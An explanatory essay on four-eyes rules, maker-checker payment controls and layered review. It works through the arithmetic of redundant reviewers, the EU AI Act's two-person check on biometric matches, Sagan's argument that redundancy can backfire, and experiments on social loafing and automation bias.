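# Four-eyes rules, maker-checker controls and layered review: do more reviewers catch more errors?

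## What are four-eyes rules and maker-checker controls, and what are they for?

A four-eyes rule requires at least two people to review or approve something before it takes effect. Banks apply these rules to payments and loans, hospitals to dangerous drugs, armed forces to nuclear weapons, and governments to documents on which several offices must agree. The banking form is the maker-checker control, in which one person (the maker) enters a transaction and a different person (the checker) approves it. All of these rules assume that two people miss fewer errors than one person does.

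Suppose a building firm owes a supplier €48,000. An accounts clerk logs in to the bank's website and enters the supplier's name, the account number, the amount and the date. When she submits the form, the bank's system holds the payment and passes it to a pool of colleagues whom the firm has named in advance as checkers. One of them opens it on his own computer or phone, reads what the clerk entered, and releases or rejects the payment. Citi, an American bank, offers its business customers roughly this procedure, as Kayhan describes in *Why Dual Approval Matters* (2024).

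The checker sees the clerk's entry, but whether he also sees the invoice, or the email in which the supplier announced a new account number, depends on how the firm organises its work. The system only stops the clerk from releasing her own payment and, if set up to do so, holds each checker to an approval limit. The firm decides which payments need a second person, so it can exempt small ones and let one person send them alone. Kayhan recommends naming at least three checkers for each type of transaction, so that holidays and illness do not hold up the business. Only one of them has to approve a given payment, so it still needs only two people, the clerk and one checker.

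### Neighbouring terms

Authorities contradict one another about which of these terms includes which. Segregation of duties means splitting a process into parts and giving the parts to different people. In the standard example from *Four eyes*, a page on the Association of Corporate Treasurers' ACT Wiki, a bank's front office does the deal, its back office settles the money, and neither does the other's job. *Four eyes* treats the four-eyes principle as one example of segregation of duties and defines it by its aim, which is that nobody should be able "both to commit and to conceal fraud or errors". The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, instead lists segregation of duties as one example of the four-eyes principle.

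Under segregation of duties, nobody has to judge anybody else's work. The settlements clerk pays for the trade that the dealer agreed, and if the dealer got the price wrong, the mistake may come to light when someone compares two sets of records. Under a strict four-eyes rule, a second person examines the same item and judges it. The Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* uses this stricter sense, calling for a second individual who is both independent and competent.

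Dual control is stricter still, because both people must be present at the same moment. The simplest example is a safe with two locks, where two employees hold one key each. A famous example is a missile crew's launch keys, whose slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. The two-person rule applies dual control to security by forbidding anyone to be alone with a dangerous asset or to act on it alone. It differs in practice from a maker-checker control, although the Open Risk Manual uses "two-person rule" as another name for four eyes. A maker-checker control only has to stop unapproved entries from taking effect, so the clerk in the building firm can sit alone at the payment screen all day. A technician alone with a warhead can do harm at once, so the two-person rule has to control who is in the room.

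### Fraud, mistakes and names on a record

People who defend these rules usually have more than one benefit in mind. Kayhan lists payment scams, stolen passwords, processing errors and fraud by employees as risks that a second approver reduces. She is writing for a bank that provides the service, and she gives no figures for how often the second approver stops any of them. Her list also mixes purposes that are achieved in different ways.

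The oldest purpose of these controls is to make theft require an accomplice. A clerk who wants to pay herself must either recruit the checker or gamble that he will not look, and so must an outsider who has stolen her password. In both cases, the control works mostly because the thief fears that the checker might look, so the checker does not need to be very good at spotting fraud.

Catching honest mistakes is different, because fear of being caught doesn't deter someone who doesn't know she has made one. The checker must look at the field that is wrong and have some way of knowing what it should contain. Suppose he reads one payment in ten carefully and approves the rest without checking them. A dishonest clerk then runs a 10% risk of exposure on each attempt and a risk of about 65% over ten attempts, which would deter most people. That risk has no effect on a clerk who accidentally swaps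 two digits in an account number, and the checker will catch at most one in ten such errors. The same control is therefore a respectable defence against theft but a poor one against typing errors.

Scams combine fraud by an outsider with an honest mistake inside the firm. If a clerk believes a fraudster's false invoice and enters the payment, a checker who compares the entry with the same invoice will find no discrepancy. The checker needs a source that the fraudster does not control, such as a telephone number already on file.

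"Independent" also has two meanings here, one concerning motive, which matters for stopping fraud, and one concerning statistics, which matters for catching mistakes. The Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026) uses the first. Following the auditors' professional institute, it defines independence as freedom from conditions that threaten an auditor's ability to work without bias. A firm can secure this with separate departments, bosses and bonuses. In the statistical sense, reviewers are independent if one reviewer's chance of missing an error is the same whether or not another reviewer missed it. Two people from rival departments, with no loyalty to each other, can completely lack this second kind of independence if both trust the same misleading screen.

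A third purpose is to record who is answerable. An investigator who finds two names in a log knows whom to ask, but not whether either person read the document, and each can say that he relied on the other. Some regulators have anticipated this. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Article (2)*, part of its rules on internal control, divides a bank into three "lines of defence" (the business units, the control functions such as compliance, and internal audit) and states that responsibility "does not transfer from one line of defence to the next line". A rule can't settle whether people in the first line behave accordingly, which is a question about psychology.

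### Ways to arrange reviewers

Any comparison of review arrangements needs to measure both the detection rate and false alarms. The detection rate is the share of errors that a reviewer, or a whole review process, catches. If 50 of a year's payments are wrong and the checker stops 30 of them, his detection rate is 60%. A false alarm is an objection to something that was correct. A checker who rejected every payment would have a perfect detection rate, but his false alarms would bring the firm to a halt.

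In layered review, several people or offices check the same item, either one after another or side by side. The building firm's payment goes through a sequence, whereas two examiners marking separate copies of the same exam script work side by side. Reviews also differ in what each reviewer knows. In open sequential review, each reviewer sees what the earlier ones decided; in blind parallel review, reviewers judge the same item without seeing each other's verdicts. Timing and knowledge are separate choices, though people often conflate them. A second reviewer can work later than the first and still be blind if someone gives her a clean copy, and committee members can read a paper at the same time but hear one another's opinions before they vote. In a primed check, the first person tells the second what to expect ("that's ten milligrams, yes?") and the second confirms it.

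Maker-checker review is inherently open, meaning the checker knows that a colleague has already looked at the payment and thought it correct. Otherwise, it would not be in his queue.

Organisations also need a rule for when an item is blocked. If any one reviewer can block it, each extra reviewer brings another chance to catch an error and another chance to raise a false alarm. If all of them must object, false alarms become rarer but more errors get through. Payment systems normally let any reviewer block an item, so a firm that requires two approvals after the clerk's entry gives two people a veto. Other settings send disagreements to arbitration, where a further judgement settles the case. Under each rule, how much a second person adds depends heavily on whether the reviewers' judgements are statistically independent, and the gain can be surprisingly small.

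The arithmetic also assumes that each reviewer's detection rate is the same whether or not others are checking. Psychologists describe two effects that could lower it. Social loafing is working less hard on a shared task than one would alone. Diffusion of responsibility is the weakening of each person's sense of duty to act when others could act too. Either can occur without the other. A reviewer may read every line, notice something odd, and still leave it for the next person to raise, which could easily happen in the pool of three checkers. Routine may also make reviewers less effective. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision warns that continuously performing similar tasks can harm an internal auditor's critical judgement, and recommends rotating staff.

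### What bank regulators require

The Basel Committee's core principles for supervisors, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), call for internal controls that separate the functions of committing the bank, paying out its funds, and accounting for its assets and liabilities. Under checks and balances, or the "four-eyes principle", they list "segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets, double signatures". The Central Bank of the UAE has put this list, almost word for word, into binding rules for its banks.

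The Basel text lists forms of control, and a bank can meet that list with a second signature from someone who has not read what they are signing. The text partly addresses this problem. It asks supervisors to determine that back-office and control staff have enough expertise and authority to be an effective check on the people who bring in business, and it expects internal audit to test whether controls work. But it sets no detection rate and leaves the choice of test to the bank.

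Germany applies the four-eyes idea to a bank's top management. "Credit institutions must have at least two managing directors", according to BaFin's *Banking business*, the German supervisor's guide for firms seeking a licence. Both must be suitable and of good repute, and have enough time for the job. Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2026* still lists the same condition. But if each director may sign alone, having two does not ensure that both review any particular decision. Austria's banking act, which JUSLINE reproduces, addresses sole signing power in the same clause that requires two managers.

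### Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law that puts special duties on "high-risk" AI systems, includes a four-eyes rule for one use only, remote biometric identification. When a system produces a match, the organisation using it may not act on it or base a decision on it until two or more people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Those people must be competent, trained and authorised to do so (European Commission, *Article 14*). The rule exists because an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned, according to the explanatory *Recital 73*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

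The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces, voices or other bodily data with a database. The definition excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The Commission's *Biometrics* guidance includes a system that compares stadium camera footage with a database after an incident to find the offenders, but excludes a camera at the stadium entrance that picks out banned supporters, because people step up to it to get in. Unlocking a phone and logging in to a bank account are also excluded.

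Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt only where EU or national law considers the two-person requirement disproportionate. Several of the Commission's examples of systems the requirement covers are police work, such as tracing a burglary suspect from a private camera or a terrorist living under a false identity. A country that used the exemption broadly would remove the second person from many of the cases in which a false match does the most harm.

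The word "separately" clearly requires two acts of checking, but neither the article nor the recital requires that the second person be kept from seeing the first one's verdict. Under the recital, the two people may belong to the same organisation, one of them may be the person operating the system, and automatic entries in the system's log can be enough of a record. Both people also start from a match that the machine has already proposed. This creates a danger of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Another paragraph of Article 14 addresses it by saying that the people overseeing the system should be able to remain aware of the tendency.

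It will be hard to tell whether the rule works. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of time and money. For Article 14(5), a checklist would show whether the log has two entries for each match. An empirical test would have to plant false matches to see whether the second person ever catches one that the first has confirmed.

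The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments came into force on 27 July. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the rule to 2 December 2027 for this class of system. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

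## How much should a second reviewer add in theory?

### Independent reviewers

Suppose a document contains 20 errors and each reviewer catches 60% of the errors present. One reviewer catches 12 and misses 8. If a second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, he catches 60% of those 8, leaving about 3 that both missed. A third reviewer would leave about 1.

If each reviewer independently catches a share p of the errors, n reviewers together catch a share 1 − (1 − p)^n on average, because an error gets through only if all of them miss it. With 20 errors and reviewers who each catch 60%, two reviewers catch 84%, three catch 94% and four catch 97%. The second reviewer catches nearly 5 errors that the first missed, the third catches about 2 more and the fourth less than 1.

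This arithmetic comes from engineering. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes an illustration by Jonathan Bendor, who studied redundancy in government. If a car has two separate brake circuits and each fails with probability 1/10, both fail with probability 1/100. Engineers can build the circuits so that a fault in one does not affect the other, but it is much harder to make two reviewers independent when they read the same document and went through the same training.

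### When reviewers miss the same errors

Reviewers can lack independence even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose 10 of the 20 errors are easy and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other 10 are hard and each reviewer catches only 30%. On average, one reviewer still catches 12 errors, but two reviewers together now miss 5 instead of 3, and almost all of those 5 are hard ones.

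Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the reviewers' misses are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. If each reviewer misses a share q, the share that gets past both is q² + ρq(1 − q). The first term is the result for independent reviewers, and the second is the penalty for overlap. In the example with easy and hard errors, q is 0.4 and ρ works out at 0.375, so the pair misses 0.16 + 0.09, or 25%. At a correlation of 1 the pair misses 40%, the same as one person, and the second reviewer has added nothing. (The overlap between two reviewers' lists can also help to estimate how many errors neither found, but a simple estimate again needs independence.)

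A second reviewer is therefore useful to the extent that he differs from the first. In *On Diversity, and the Elusiveness of Independence*, Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, writes that people who ask a colleague to check their work expect a different outlook to expose problems they missed.

Nuclear safety analysts have to put numbers on the overlap, because they estimate how often an operator will make a mistake that a colleague then fails to catch. In 1980 Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann drafted a handbook on human reliability for America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They called independence between two people's errors "most unusual", so an analyst usually can't just square one person's error rate. They sorted dependence between two tasks into five levels, each with its own formula. In the table, N is the share of errors that the second checker would miss if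 his work were independent of the first person's. The last two columns assume that N is 0.1 and that the first person also misses 10%.

| Dependence | Second checker's miss rate once the first has missed | Result for N = 0.1 | Share that gets past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.1 | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 5.5% |
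| Complete | 1 | 1 | 10% |

For two equally good reviewers, these formulas are the same as the correlation formula, with ρ set at 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. They also set a minimum for the second checker's miss rate. At high dependence, he misses at least half of the errors that got past the first person, however careful he is. This matters more when the reviewers are better. If each misses 1 error in 100, the predicted share that gets past both is 1 in 10,000 under independence, but about 1 in 200 under high dependence.

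The five levels are conventions, and Swain and Guttmann did not present them as measurements. They gave no set rules for choosing among the three middle levels and told analysts to use real data wherever it existed. In general, they said, dependence rises when two tasks are close in time and space, and when the people involved have similar status, training and responsibilities. They advised analysts in doubt between two levels to pick the higher.

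One of their examples is a man checking his own tax return. If he adds a column of figures from top to bottom twice, they assign high dependence, because he is likely to repeat any mistake. If he adds it from bottom to top the second time, they assign low dependence. Even a professional tax firm depends completely on the records he brings in, so a believable false receipt will get past both him and the firm. Dependence thus varies with the type of error, and two people can be nearly independent when checking arithmetic but unable to catch errors in each other's sources.

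For a sequence of three or more tasks, the handbook counts only the influence of the task immediately before each one, a simplification it describes as not entirely valid. This simplification is probably too optimistic for layered review. In the example with easy and hard errors, the second reviewer misses 62.5% of what the first missed, but a third would miss 69% of what got past both, because the errors that remain are mostly hard. In later guidance, the NRC asks analysts to identify what connects two human failures and how the first changes the conditions for the second.

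### How much loafing cancels out a second reviewer

Suppose social loafing lowers each reviewer's detection rate from p to r. If their misses are still independent, n reviewers together catch a share 1 − (1 − r)^n of errors. This exceeds p, the share one person catches working alone, only if r is above the break-even rate of 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n).

For two reviewers who would each catch 60% alone, the break-even rate is 37%. The pair would do worse than one of them alone only if each went from catching 12 of the 20 errors to catching 7 or fewer. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, found that people checked a machine about a quarter less often when they believed a partner was checking it too. A fall of that size would take each reviewer from 60% to 45%, and together they would still catch 70%.

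Very good reviewers can relax less before the benefit of pairing them disappears. Two people who would each catch 90% of errors alone do no better together than one alone if each catches only 68% when paired. For two who would each catch 99% alone, that point is 90%. A drop of less than a tenth cancels the whole benefit in the second case because one person working alone would miss so few errors.

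Loafing also does more damage when reviewers tend to miss the same errors. With a correlation of 0.5, which matches the handbook's high dependence, the break-even rate for reviewers who each catch 60% of errors alone rises from 37% to 48%. The pair does worse than one person if each reviewer's catch rate falls by more than about a fifth. A moderate amount of both loafing and correlation can therefore make a second reviewer harmful, though either alone would not easily do so.

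### Sagan's argument that redundancy can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that more guards could make the sites less secure because of common causes of failure, overconfidence and shirking.

A common cause disables every component at once. In Sagan's example, which Farnam Street reproduces, 40% of an aircraft's engine failures destroy the other engines too, perhaps by starting a fire. Suppose each engine fails on one flight in 1,000 and the aircraft can fly on any one engine. With a single engine, the aircraft is lost once in 1,000 flights. A second engine cuts this to 0.8 losses per 1,000 flights, since both engines almost never fail separately on the same flight. A third raises it to 1.2, because one more engine can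 fail and destroy the others. According to Sagan, Boeing used an analysis of this kind when it settled on two engines for the 777.

Sometimes a common cause only limits what extra components can add, rather than making them harmful. According to NASA's *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, no amount of redundancy can make failure less likely than the common cause itself. If 2 of the 20 errors come from a reference book that every reviewer trusts, a hundred reviewers will find at most 18. Zietsman (2026) found such a limit in a small test of AI code reviewers. Four models each reviewed the same function for checking medical diagnosis codes five times, and none of the 20 reviews found the planted bug, which broke a rule in published coding guidelines.

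An extra person can do harm only by bringing a new way for the whole system to fail. An extra guard can do this because he may be working for the other side. An extra payment checker can too, if any one checker in the pool may release a payment, because a dishonest clerk then has one more possible accomplice. An extra reader of a report usually can't, unless later readers take her approval as a reason not to check it themselves.

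Sagan argued that having a backup makes people overconfident, so they take more risks. He applied this argument to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in its booster rocket. Four senior managers at Thiokol, the company that made the booster, at first supported postponing the launch. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that a second O-ring backed up the first, but the cold had affected both rings. Other explanations for the decision include pressure to launch on time and the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of how NASA had come to treat risky conditions as normal under its rules.

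In a maker-checker control, overconfidence would mean that the maker works faster because someone will check her entries. If she makes 20 errors without a checker, a checker who catches 60% of errors would let 8 of them through. She would have to make more than 50 errors before the firm was worse off than with no checker.

Sagan also worked through an example of shirking, using research on witnesses to crimes. A lone witness calls the police 75% of the time, and each additional witness makes any one person 15% less likely to call, according to Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe*. The result depends greatly on whether "15%" means 15 percentage points or 15% of the previous figure, so the table shows both.

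| Witnesses | Each one's chance of calling, falling by 15 points | Chance that someone calls | Each one's chance of calling, falling by 15% of the previous figure | Chance that someone calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 64% | 87% |
| 3 | 45% | 83% | 54% | 90% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 46% | 92% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% | 39% | 92% |

Cymek and colleagues report Sagan's result as showing that crews of two or three are more reliable than one person, but larger crews become less reliable than one. The figures roughly match this pattern if each person's chance of calling the police falls by 15 percentage points with each person added, although a group of four is still marginally better than one person. If the chance instead falls by 15% of its previous value, groups improve up to five people and don't become less reliable than a lone witness until there are fourteen.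 Sagan therefore probably meant percentage points. But a fall that steep can't continue for long, since it would mean that nobody in a group of six ever called the police. His example shows that shirking could in principle outweigh the benefit of extra people, but it is weak evidence that a third or fourth reviewer usually does harm.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on a popular example. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, after more than 100 people had reviewed it. Don Norman, a design researcher, suspected that the error survived partly because so many people were checking, and wrote in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) that fewer reviewers would have had a better chance of catching it. Yet if 100 people had examined the switches independently, each with only a 5% chance of noticing the error, the chance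 that all of them missed it would have been less than 1%. It seems more likely that most of them never looked at the switches, or that they all relied on the same drawing.

Several experts replied to Sagan. Matthew Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted the three mechanisms and added others, but he pointed out that they prove only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. George Apostolakis questioned whether extra guards count as redundancy at all, because one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. Similarly, if a lawyer reads only the legal paragraphs of a document and an accountant reads only the figures, each error still has only one reviewer, however many people sign.

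Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested the three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a guard force. Adding guards backfired through common causes, namely infiltration by terrorists. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse, while overconfidence alone did not cause a backfire. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the capacity to supervise guards stayed constant while the force grew, which made each guard easier for terrorists to recruit. If supervision had grown with the force, more guards might still have improved security.

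### The volunteer's dilemma

Sagan drew on psychology for the claim that people shirk. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann derived shirking from self-interest alone, using a game theory model called the volunteer's dilemma. Each of n people can check an item, which takes effort they value at c. One check is enough to prevent a loss for everyone. If nobody checks, each person loses L, which is larger than c. Someone working alone will always check, because c is smaller than L. In a group, each person would prefer to leave the job to somebody else.

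Suppose each of the n reviewers skips the check with the same probability, s. In equilibrium, checking and skipping must be equally attractive, or everyone would switch to the better option. A reviewer who checks loses c, and one who skips loses L if all the others skip too, which happens with probability s^(n−1). Setting c equal to the expected loss from skipping, L × s^(n−1), gives s = (c/L)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that nobody checks is s^n, or (c/L)^(n/(n−1)).

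If checking costs a tenth of the loss, each member of a pair skips 10% of the time, and nobody checks in 1% of cases. In a group of four, each person skips 46% of the time, and nobody checks in 4.6% of cases. The chance that nobody checks approaches 10% as the group grows. One person alone would always check, so in this model every added person makes it more likely that nobody does.

That bleak result assumes that any single check is certain to find the error, so a second check only helps if the first person skips theirs. It also assumes that checking takes everyone the same effort, that everyone loses the same amount if the error is missed, and that people choose without knowing what the others will do. In a company, most of the loss usually falls on the firm, and an employee whose own share is too small to justify the effort of checking will skip it even when he is the only reviewer. The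 game also has other equilibria, in which one particular person always checks and everyone else relies on her. A manager can steer a group towards one of these by naming the person responsible for each item, but the firm then has only one reviewer per item.

In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) modelled reviewers who choose how hard to look, not just whether to check. Each team member picks a miss rate, and lower miss rates take more effort. If an error gets past everyone, all members receive the same punishment. Cheng proved that every member relaxes as the team grows. Larger teams still catch more errors if each halving of a reviewer's miss rate takes more effort than the previous halving. They catch fewer if it takes less effort, and the same number if it takes the same effort, because members then relax just enough to cancel out each newcomer. The last few errors in a document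 usually take the most effort to find, so the first case seems the most realistic, though the improvement will be smaller than the formula for independent reviewers predicts.

### What extra approvers cost

All these calculations leave out false alarms, which the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed in 1986. In what they called a hierarchy, a proposal goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. If each reviewer independently approves a share g of good proposals and a share b of bad ones, n reviewers approve g^n of the good and b^n of the bad, so each added reviewer reduces the share of good proposals approved as well as the share of bad ones.

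Suppose a firm makes 1,000 payments a year, 50 of them wrong, and each approver stops 60% of the wrong payments and 10% of the correct ones that reach them. The first approver stops 30 wrong payments and 95 correct ones. A second stops 12 more wrong payments and about 86 more correct ones, and a third stops about 5 more wrong and 77 more correct. Ignoring the cost of the approvers' time, the first is worth having if a wrong payment costs the firm more than about 3 times as much as holding up a correct one. The second is worth adding if it costs more than about 7 times as much, and the third if it costs more than about 16 times as much. A third approver might easily be worthwhile for a €1 million transfer that a bank could never recover, but probably not for a €40 refund.

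Sah and Stiglitz contrasted this with a polyarchy, in which a proposal goes ahead if any one reviewer approves it. With the same two approvers, the firm would hold up only about 10 correct payments a year instead of 180, but it would send out 32 wrong ones instead of 8.

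## Do people check less when they know someone else will check?

The harm from loafing depends on how much less effort people make when they share a task. Psychologists were measuring this drop long before anyone applied the idea to double checks.

### Bystanders and shared tasks

In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané put students in separate rooms to hold a discussion over an intercom. During the discussion, a recording imitated a participant having an epileptic seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. This diffusion of responsibility almost exactly cancels the benefit of having more listeners. If listeners acted independently at these rates, at least one would go for help 86% of the time with two listeners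 and 84% of the time with five.

Going for help is a single decision, whereas checking takes sustained effort, so research on social loafing is more relevant here. In 1979 Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins asked students to shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones. Students who believed one other person was shouting with them made 82% as much noise as they made alone, and those who believed five others were shouting made 74%. They were in fact shouting alone, so poor coordination can't explain the drop. Alan Ingham and colleagues had used the same deception in 1974 with people pulling a rope, as Schimmel and Daniel describe in *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*.

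In 1993, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined 78 studies of how hard people work in groups. They concluded that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their own effort to help produce a result they value. Effort falls most when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a person expects a colleague to do well, and when one person's work duplicates another's. Double checks usually meet the last two conditions, because they duplicate work by design and the colleague is usually competent.

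### Proofreaders and flight crews

Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, studied people doing a routine error-checking task and found that a backup can strengthen or obscure a person's sense of accountability, which can improve both accuracy and time spent on the task. According to Cymek's summary (2024, in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*), people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not. Easing off after a good first checker is partly sensible because few errors remain, but the second checker is there to catch those errors.

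In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared individuals with pairs in a simple flight simulation. *Automation*, a report Skitka wrote for NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They had to keep an aircraft symbol on target while watching gauges and a map, with help from an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

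On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. If individuals miss 1.85 of six events, two people working independently would both miss only about 0.6 of the six. With 48 crews in each group, an improvement that large would have been hard to overlook.

Loafing is only one possible reason why the study found no benefit from a second person. It did not record how often each person looked at the gauges, and both members of a pair may have trusted the same faulty aid. The second person was also a weak backup, because only the "pilot" could press the buttons and the "co-pilot" had to solve 75 multiplication problems while monitoring. Telling crews that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one.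 Crews taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the aid did not announce.

Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published a companion study of professional pilots in 2001. Cymek counts it as further evidence that crews have no advantage over individuals. However, Skitka notes that the simulation used only two-person crews, with no matching group of pilots flying alone. The study therefore shows that two professionals can still trust a machine too much, but not whether one alone would have done worse.

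### Four eyes in a simulated chemical plant

To separate loafing from other causes, researchers have to record what each person checks. Cymek and colleagues did this in their 2016 experiment with 36 people, all but one of them students. Each participant ran a simulated control room for 48 minutes. They had to order chemicals using mental arithmetic, open and close valves to change a coolant, and monitor an automated system that controlled a series of reaction chambers, all at the same time.

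On each of 144 monitoring trials, the system displayed its diagnosis of a chamber, such as "temperature high", and its planned action. A participant could verify the diagnosis by clicking on two readings. A trial counted as a full cross-check only if the same person opened both. Anyone who did not start checking within five seconds lost the chance.

Based on the experiment's instructions, some participants believed that they alone were responsible for all three jobs. The others each met a partner, who sat behind a partition, and learned that both of them would monitor the same system. The experimenters told them that only the team's performance counted, and that if either partner detected a fault, both would get the credit. The partners could not talk or see each other's screens.

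The table compares the results with two calculations that assume the partners' skipped checks were independent.

| | Trials fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| Each person with a partner | 85 | 59% |
| The two partners combined | 125 | 87% |
| Calculated: two people who each check as much as someone working alone | 137 | 95% |
| Calculated: two people who each check 85 trials | 119 | 83% |

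If each partner had checked as much as a person working alone, a pair would have covered about 137 trials, 25 more than one person. The real pairs covered 125, only 13 more. They fell short because each partner checked about a quarter less. Overlap does not explain the shortfall, since the pairs covered slightly more trials than two people checking independently at that reduced rate would have covered.

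Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can fully offset the gain from a second person, because pairs did not check significantly more trials than one person alone (125 against 112, p = 0.18). Their data are poor evidence for that conclusion. Pairs left 40% fewer trials unchecked (19 against 32), and the published test result implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6 fewer checks than one person to about 31 more. That range includes the 25 extra checks expected if neither person loafed. The evidence for loafing itself is fairly good, since people checked fewer trials each in pairs than alone (85 against 112, p = 0.03).

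As the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more, while people with partners checked slightly less. The pairs had a clear lead in the first two of twelve blocks, but almost none in most of the others. If the decline continued through an eight-hour shift, a pair might end up doing worse than one person, but the experiment was too short to test this.

The experiment could measure only how much people checked, not how many errors they caught, because the automated system never made a mistake. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured errors caught in two experiments where the automation sometimes failed. People who had a partner and expected to be scored only as a team found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person.

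Whether a 25% drop is enough to cause that result depends on how many failures people catch when they work alone. If partners' misses are independent, the drop cancels the whole benefit of working in a pair only when a person working alone would catch about 89% of failures. If people would catch fewer than that alone, a pair should still catch more than one person, unless the partners tend to miss the same failures.

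### Individual feedback

The 2018 experiments also included people who had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance. They made about as many checks and found about as many failures as people working alone, and their teams did better than individuals. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013), which had 46 participants, also found that those with a partner checked less and were more likely to miss a surprise failure, but that the prospect of individual feedback reduced the effect.

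Karau and Williams's account explains why individual feedback works. When only the team's score counts, one partner's check makes a difference only if the other partner skips that trial. If one partner checks 78% of trials, 78% of the other's checks add nothing to the score. With individual feedback, every check counts towards the checker's own result, whatever the partner does.

Having their name in a log doesn't necessarily affect checkers in the same way as expecting feedback on how well they monitored, as Cymek's participants did, because a log shows only who was on duty. A checker who approves 500 correct payments without reading them leaves the same record as one who studies every line. Their employer can tell them apart only when a wrong payment comes to light, or by planting wrong payments as a test.

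Accountability may also be harder to impose on professionals. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried imposing it on pilots in a simulated airline-type flight deck, and it had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this link only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

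### When people do not loaf

Some experiments have found no loafing. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, studied people who search for flaws in materials without damaging them, a common safety check in the nuclear industry. Participants looked for cracks and pores in ultrasound images of a copper component, and those who believed a second inspector would follow them put in as much effort as those working alone.

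She then told some second inspectors that the person before them was highly experienced. She expected them to relax, but reports that they performed better than second inspectors who had not been told this. Cymek, summarizing the same experiment, says that the two groups detected equally many flaws. The supposed expert had found only 66% of the flaws, and the second inspectors could see that he was missing some. Bertović suggests that they may have worked harder to make up for him, which psychologists call social compensation. Conte and Jacobs found the opposite effect when the first checker was highly reliable.

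Cymek's later work also supports using a second person. In her 2024 experiments, people searched simulated mammograms for rare targets, either alone or as one of two inspectors working in turn. Pairs found more targets than individuals did, whether or not the second inspector could see what the first had marked. When the second inspector could not see the marks, neither inspector loafed, though the pairs raised more false alarms than individuals did. A 2022 experiment by Cymek and Dietrich Manzey also found that pairs detected more defects than individuals.

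Two features of the mammogram task may explain the difference. The participants had nothing else to do, whereas in the simulated chemical plant checking took time away from two other jobs. The targets were also hard to find. First inspectors in one of the experiments found only 45% of them, so a second search was worthwhile. For people who find 45% of targets alone, each partner's rate would have to fall to 26% before the pair did no better than one person.

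Research on teamwork in general is similarly mixed. *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?* (Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier, 2021) combined 622 comparisons of individual work with teamwork and found no overall effect on effort. People worked harder in some teams and less hard in others, depending largely on whether the team could do without their contribution and whether they could compare themselves with teammates. They reported working harder when they did, but not working less hard. This fits the 2016 experiment, where people with partners checked less but rated their motivation about as highly as people working alone did. A manager therefore can't find out whether checkers are loafing by asking them.

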